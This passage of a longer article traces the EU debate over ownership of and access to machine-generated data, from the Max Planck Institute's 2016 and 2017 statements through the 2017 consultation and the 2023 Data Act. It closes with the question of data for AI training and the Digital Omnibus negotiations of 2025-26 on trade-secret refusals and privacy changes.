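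The right to data portability in the General Data Protection Regulation offers a partial model. People can use it without ending their contract, and Drexl would likewise let device users have data sent to a service provider, such as an independent repair firm. But portability does not cover non-personal data such as soil moisture, or conclusions that a company derives from its records, so an access right for connected devices would have to cover more kinds of data. Portability also does not oblige companies to make their systems compatible.

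### Fees and sectors

Access need not be free. The Commission's option of paid access relied on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, a standard used in licensing technical patents. Drexl would let manufacturers charge a royalty on such terms, and courts could review the terms.

Kerber would make the fee depend on what the data cost to produce. If they are a by-product and cost almost nothing, low or no payment may be enough. If they are expensive to produce, he would require a high payment or be much more reluctant to order access. The European Commission's staff also distinguish between claimants that compete with the data holder and those that do not. A navigation service that uses a carmaker's pothole readings does not take car sales from that carmaker, but a rival carmaker might.

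EU law already had a sector rule of this kind. A 2007 regulation obliges car manufacturers to give independent repair firms access to repair and maintenance information. The regulation did this without creating ownership of the information. Kerber cites it to support the Institute's argument that lawmakers can define access rights directly, rather than as exceptions to an exclusive right.

He sees the best case for access rights in sectors where several parties help to produce the same data or need them for their work. Farmers want data from all their machines, whatever the make, and each manufacturer wants data from all the machines it has sold. For connected cars, the interested parties also include drivers, parts suppliers, insurers, repair firms and road authorities. If one firm alone controls the data, it can charge the others high fees, and they may hesitate to invest in working with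 it.

Even so, Kerber wants proof of a market failure in each sector before the law intervenes. Manufacturers that compete for customers have a reason to offer data access voluntarily, and a farmer can choose a tractor partly on that basis. He expects market failure to be more likely with cars, because so many parties would have to negotiate. Drexl also prefers rules for individual sectors, but he would accept a general access right alongside them, with judges weighing the interests in each case. A general right would cover new kinds of devices sooner, but firms would be unsure which data they must share until the courts had ruled.

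## What the EU did: from the 2017 consultation to the Data Act and AI training data

The European Union never created the data producer's right. In December 2023 it adopted the Data Act, a regulation that includes an access right for users of connected devices. The Institute had argued for both outcomes, but many others also opposed data ownership, and the Data Act differs from the Institute's proposal in several ways.

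### The 2016 statement in the Commission's papers

European Commission officials knew of the 2016 statement before they put the data producer's right up for discussion. Their staff document of January 2017 cites it in three notes. A note on the debate in Germany lists it among 13 academic works. In the pages on the data producer's right, the staff name two supporters, Zech and Becker, and five critics: the Institute, Kerber, the law professor Daniel Zimmer, the OECD and Plattform Industrie 4.0, a government-sponsored industry forum. In the pages on access, they count the Institute among those who support wider re-use of company data "at least in principle". The qualification was needed because the Institute's 2016 statement supported regulating access only if problems accumulated.

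The citations show that officials had read the statement, but the Commission put the right forward anyway. Zech had more effect on the details than the statement did. The Commission's staff cite him on the distinction between signs and their meaning, the comparison with possession, and investment as a reason for giving someone the right.

The idea of compulsory access also had older sources. EU chemicals law already made companies share the results of safety studies to avoid repeating animal tests. A French law of October 2016 required some companies to open up data of public interest. In 1992 the Commission had proposed requiring makers of publicly available databases to license material unavailable elsewhere, but the legislature removed this duty from the database directive. The staff also report a view from an October 2016 conference that defining access rights mattered more than defining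 ownership.

### The consultation of 2017

The European Commission's consultation ran from 10 January to 26 April 2017, and the Institute's second statement is dated the day it closed. The online survey received 380 responses, 332 of them from businesses and other organisations, according to the Commission's *Summary report of the public consultation on Building a European Data Economy* (2017). Most respondents opposed ownership-type rights, as the Institute did, but they also opposed duties to license data, which the Institute was prepared to accept in some form.

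Companies had their own reasons for this combination. Most wanted to keep deciding who gets their data and on what terms. A manufacturer that has exclusive control of the data in practice already has this power, and a right for its customers would threaten that power as much as a duty to share would. DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies, wanted no legislation.

The survey was open to anyone who chose to answer, so it does not measure the opinion of European business as a whole, but some of the answers point to problems with access. Of the 283 respondents who answered a question about acquiring data from other businesses, 47% had experienced difficulties. Three quarters of respondents shared some data, but most of these did so only within their own corporate group or with a subcontractor. Half supported and 30% opposed a data portability right for businesses, which is close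 to an access right for users. Many also wanted some duty to license data from vehicles and smart farming, the areas where Kerber thought the case for access rules was strongest.

### Principles instead of legislation

The European Commission responded on 25 April 2018 with *Towards a common European data space*. It reported that stakeholders generally did not favour a "data ownership" right and thought it too early for general legislation on data sharing between businesses. Many said the important question was how to organise access.

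The Commission therefore relied on freedom of contract and set out five principles for agreements about machine-generated data. Contracts should specify who can access the data and for what purposes. They should recognise that several parties help to create data that arise as a by-product, and respect each side's commercial interests and secrets. They should also avoid distorting competition and, as far as possible, let customers take data elsewhere.

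The principles were not binding, so a harvester manufacturer could ignore them, and its customers had no more claim to the machines' readings than before. The Commission promised to monitor whether the principles were sufficient and to act if they were not. Twenty months after the 2016 statement, the Commission was no longer considering data ownership, but it had not taken up the access right that the Institute proposed in 2017.

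The Commission also published an evaluation of the database right in 2018. It concluded that the right does not systematically cover big data or databases that are the only source of their contents. But it noted that some academics and companies thought the right might extend to machine-generated data, and it recommended keeping the question under review.

### What the Data Act gives users

The Commission proposed the Data Act on 23 February 2022. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 13 December 2023 as Regulation 2023/2854. It has applied since 12 September 2025.

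The Act covers connected products, such as cars, harvesters and household appliances, and their related digital services. If users cannot read the data directly from the device, the data holder must give it to them on request, free of charge and in the same quality the holder has. Users can also have the data sent to another company, such as an independent garage. The holder may charge that company a reasonable fee, but a small or medium-sized company pays no more than the cost of supplying the data. The right covers raw and lightly processed readings but not conclusions the holder has drawn from them.

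This is close to the 2017 access right. The right is statutory, users do not have to show that the manufacturer is dominant, and they cannot use it to keep others from the data. Contract terms that remove the right do not bind the user, so the manufacturer cannot obtain a waiver through its conditions of sale. The Institute had found that the data producer's right could be waived in this way.

The Data Act gives rights to users, meaning those who own the product, have a temporary contractual right to use it, or receive a related digital service. The Commission had intended the data producer's right for almost the same group, the owners and long-term users of devices. The Act in effect gives the Commission's intended beneficiaries the kind of right the Institute preferred.

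As a result, the Act does not solve the problem in the Institute's example of the farmer and the contractor. The contractor counts as the user, so the farmer can get the readings only if the contractor agrees to have them sent.

In another respect the Act is broader than Drexl's 2018 version of the right, because users do not have to show they need the data. They may use non-personal data for any lawful purpose, except to develop a connected product that competes with the one the data came from. The same restriction applies to companies that receive data at the user's request. An independent garage may use brake readings to compete with the carmaker's workshops, but a rival carmaker may not use them to design a car.

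This restriction answers part of Kerber's concern about incentives, because a manufacturer does not have to help others copy its product. It also limits how much access to data can help competition. A start-up with a better harvester design cannot learn from the data of harvesters already in use, even if their owners want to share it.

Article 43 of the Data Act provides that the database right does not apply to data obtained from or generated by a connected product covered by the Act. The 2016 statement had only advised against extending the right to individual data. For connected products, the legislature went further and removed a possible exclusive right, so a manufacturer cannot use it to refuse a user's request.

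### Whether the contract rule brings ownership back

Article 4(13) of the Act is harder to reconcile with the rejection of data ownership. It allows a data holder to use non-personal data from a connected product only under a contract with the user. Before the Act, a tractor manufacturer could analyse the readings on its server without asking anyone, because nobody owned them. It now needs the customer's agreement, and the power to permit or forbid a use is a large part of ownership.

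But Article 4(13) binds only the data holder, so it lacks the main feature of an exclusive right. It gives the customer no claim against an unconnected company that obtains the readings, and no title that the customer could sell.

Article 11 comes somewhat closer to property. If a company obtains data under the Act by giving false information, or uses them for unauthorised purposes, the data holder or the user can demand that it erase them. In serious cases, the company must also stop selling products made with the data. The Commission's staff had described similar remedies in 2017 as purely defensive rights. The remedies in Article 11 depend on misconduct by the recipient, so they resemble the rules against unfair conduct that the Institute preferred to ownership. Neither article creates legal ownership of data, but the contract rule keeps one element of the data producer's right.

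Kerber is more concerned with practice. In a 2023 article, *Governance of IoT Data*, he argued that the proposed Act would not meet its objectives. Manufacturers would keep factual control of the data and obtain customers' permission to use it through the sales contract, much as he had expected them to do with the data producer's right. The manufacturer can then use the readings as before, but with contractual permission.

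The Act offers some protection against such terms, because an unfair term about data is not binding if one business imposes it on another. The EU thus introduced the review of contracts that Zech had wanted, but without creating ownership of data. The value of this protection will depend on whether farmers and small firms are willing to take their suppliers to court or to a regulator.

### The Institute's verdict and its claim of influence

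In May 2022 nine of the Institute's researchers published a statement to give the legislature detailed guidance on improving the proposal. At 124 pages, it was about ten times as long as the 2016 statement. Four of the nine, Drexl, Kim, Richter and Wiedemann, had also written the earlier text.

On its project webpage *Data Access Rights and the EU Data Act*, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition calls its evaluation of the Act "rather mixed" and is concerned that the Act will not bring the promised benefits. The Institute also writes that it "successfully opposed" the data producer's right, and that the new access right could be considered the fruit of its work.

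The claim about the data producer's right is true in that the Institute opposed the right and the Commission abandoned it. But most companies in the consultation, the OECD and the German industry forum also opposed it, so the Commission would probably have abandoned it anyway.

The Institute may have had more effect on the access right. Most companies had opposed duties to license, so the Commission did not get the idea from them. A statutory right that users cannot sign away is also close to what the Institute proposed in 2017. But similar wording does not prove influence, because the Commission already had examples in the rules on car repair and payment services, and it had promised in 2018 to act if voluntary principles failed.

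### Data for training AI

The Institute also complains that the Act "does not sufficiently target" access to data for developing artificial intelligence, which it now considers the most important challenge in the debate. The Commission had written in 2018 that the same data can improve several products without losing quality, and that this applied particularly to data for training AI applications. It encouraged companies to form "data partnerships" for this purpose but did not require them to.

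The design of the Data Act helps explain the complaint. To train a model, a developer usually needs data from many devices, while the Act gives each user a claim to the data from their own device. Unless the manufacturer cooperates, the engineering firm that wants to detect a rare bearing fault would still have to persuade thousands of farms to request that their harvesters' data be sent to it. The Act therefore helps a farmer who wants to change repair firms much more than it helps a newcomer who wants to build a model.

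Some lawyers want to give individuals more control over their data to support the use of AI. Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025), in *Data Portability Revisited*, argue that European portability rules still mainly benefit the companies that hold personal data. They want people to gather their data in a secure space under their own "dominion and control", where a personal AI doctor or adviser could use the data. This is closer to ownership than anything in the Data Act. It would suit an application that serves one person, but a developer who needs data from a million people would still have to persuade each of them.

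Access is also separate from copyright. A company that wants to train a model on gearbox readings needs the manufacturer to release them, and copyright hardly matters because raw measurements are not creative works. A company that trains a language model on newspaper articles can often find them on the web, but it needs a legal basis for copying them. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows copying for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections) if the user has lawful access. Publishers can exclude commercial mining by reserving their rights, but they cannot exclude mining by research organisations for scientific purposes.

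The AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. A publisher can use the summary to find out whether a developer may have copied its articles, but the summary does not give anyone access to the underlying data. Neither this requirement nor the mining exception grew out of the dispute over who owns machine data.

### The Digital Omnibus

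On 19 November 2025 the Commission published a Data Union Strategy, which was to "unlock high-quality data for AI", according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Alongside it, the Commission proposed two bills to simplify digital law. In May 2026 the legislature agreed on the bill amending the AI Act. The other bill, on data, privacy and cybersecurity, was still under negotiation in December.

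The data bill would make the Data Act the EU's main law on non-personal data. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that the Act would absorb the rules on public-sector data, data intermediaries and the free movement of non-personal data between member states. Public bodies can currently demand company data in cases of "exceptional need". The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, would limit this to public emergencies, such as an officially declared disaster, and the recovery from them.

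The most important change for users' access concerns trade secrets. Under the present Article 4(8), a data holder may refuse to hand over a trade secret only in exceptional circumstances. According to a note from the Council of the EU, the holder must show in each case that serious economic damage is likely despite every protective measure. Otherwise the user gets the data under confidentiality conditions, as Drexl had proposed.

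The Commission also wants to let data holders refuse to share a trade secret if there is a high risk that it will reach a company in a country with weaker legal protection, or a company controlled from such a country. Suppose an Austrian repair chain belongs to a parent company outside the EU. A carmaker could refuse to send the chain brake data that contain trade secrets if the carmaker can show a high risk that the parent company would misuse them. Under the Council's draft of May 2026, the carmaker would have to justify the refusal in writing and notify the authorities, and the chain could challenge it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig nevertheless expects, in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, that data holders will gain stronger and more readily available rights of refusal.

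According to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), a law firm's survey of the negotiations, several governments wanted wider grounds for refusal and no automatic duty to notify the authorities. By contrast, the draft opinion of Parliament's legal affairs committee would delete the new ground. It warns of "broad precautionary refusals" that could undermine access rights (European Parliament, 2026). The internal market committee's draft would forbid holders to rely on general assumptions about a country and would require a quick official review of any refusal. But the two committees in charge of the bill left trade secrets out of their joint draft report.

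Some business groups would go much further. The Czech industry confederation, SPCR (2026), asks the EU to exclude trade secrets from the Data Act altogether. This could defeat the access right for many devices, because a large collection of sensor readings may itself qualify as a trade secret. According to the Council of the EU, its presidency rejected some amendments from member states because they would reopen substantive parts of the Data Act and related laws, whereas the bill was meant to simplify them.

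There is little experience with the Act to guide these decisions. Germany's implementing law, which makes the Federal Network Agency responsible for enforcing the Act, entered into force only on 30 May 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Council's presidency acknowledged that the existing rules on trade secrets balance the protection of companies against the supply of good data for AI and research.

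The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that governments had agreed on a negotiating position. Tomas Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), written for the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. According to Rudl, the Council would let companies train AI on personal data if they have a "legitimate interest", though people could still object. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* adds that the Council kept the current definition of personal data and would allow some training on sensitive data under new safeguards.

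These privacy changes would let companies do more with data they already hold. A carmaker could find it easier to train a model on data about its drivers' journeys, but it would have no new duty to give that data to a competitor or start-up. The changes therefore do not address the Institute's complaint about access to data for AI.

The Council and Parliament cannot begin negotiations until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl reported was due in February 2027. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's talks had paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided.
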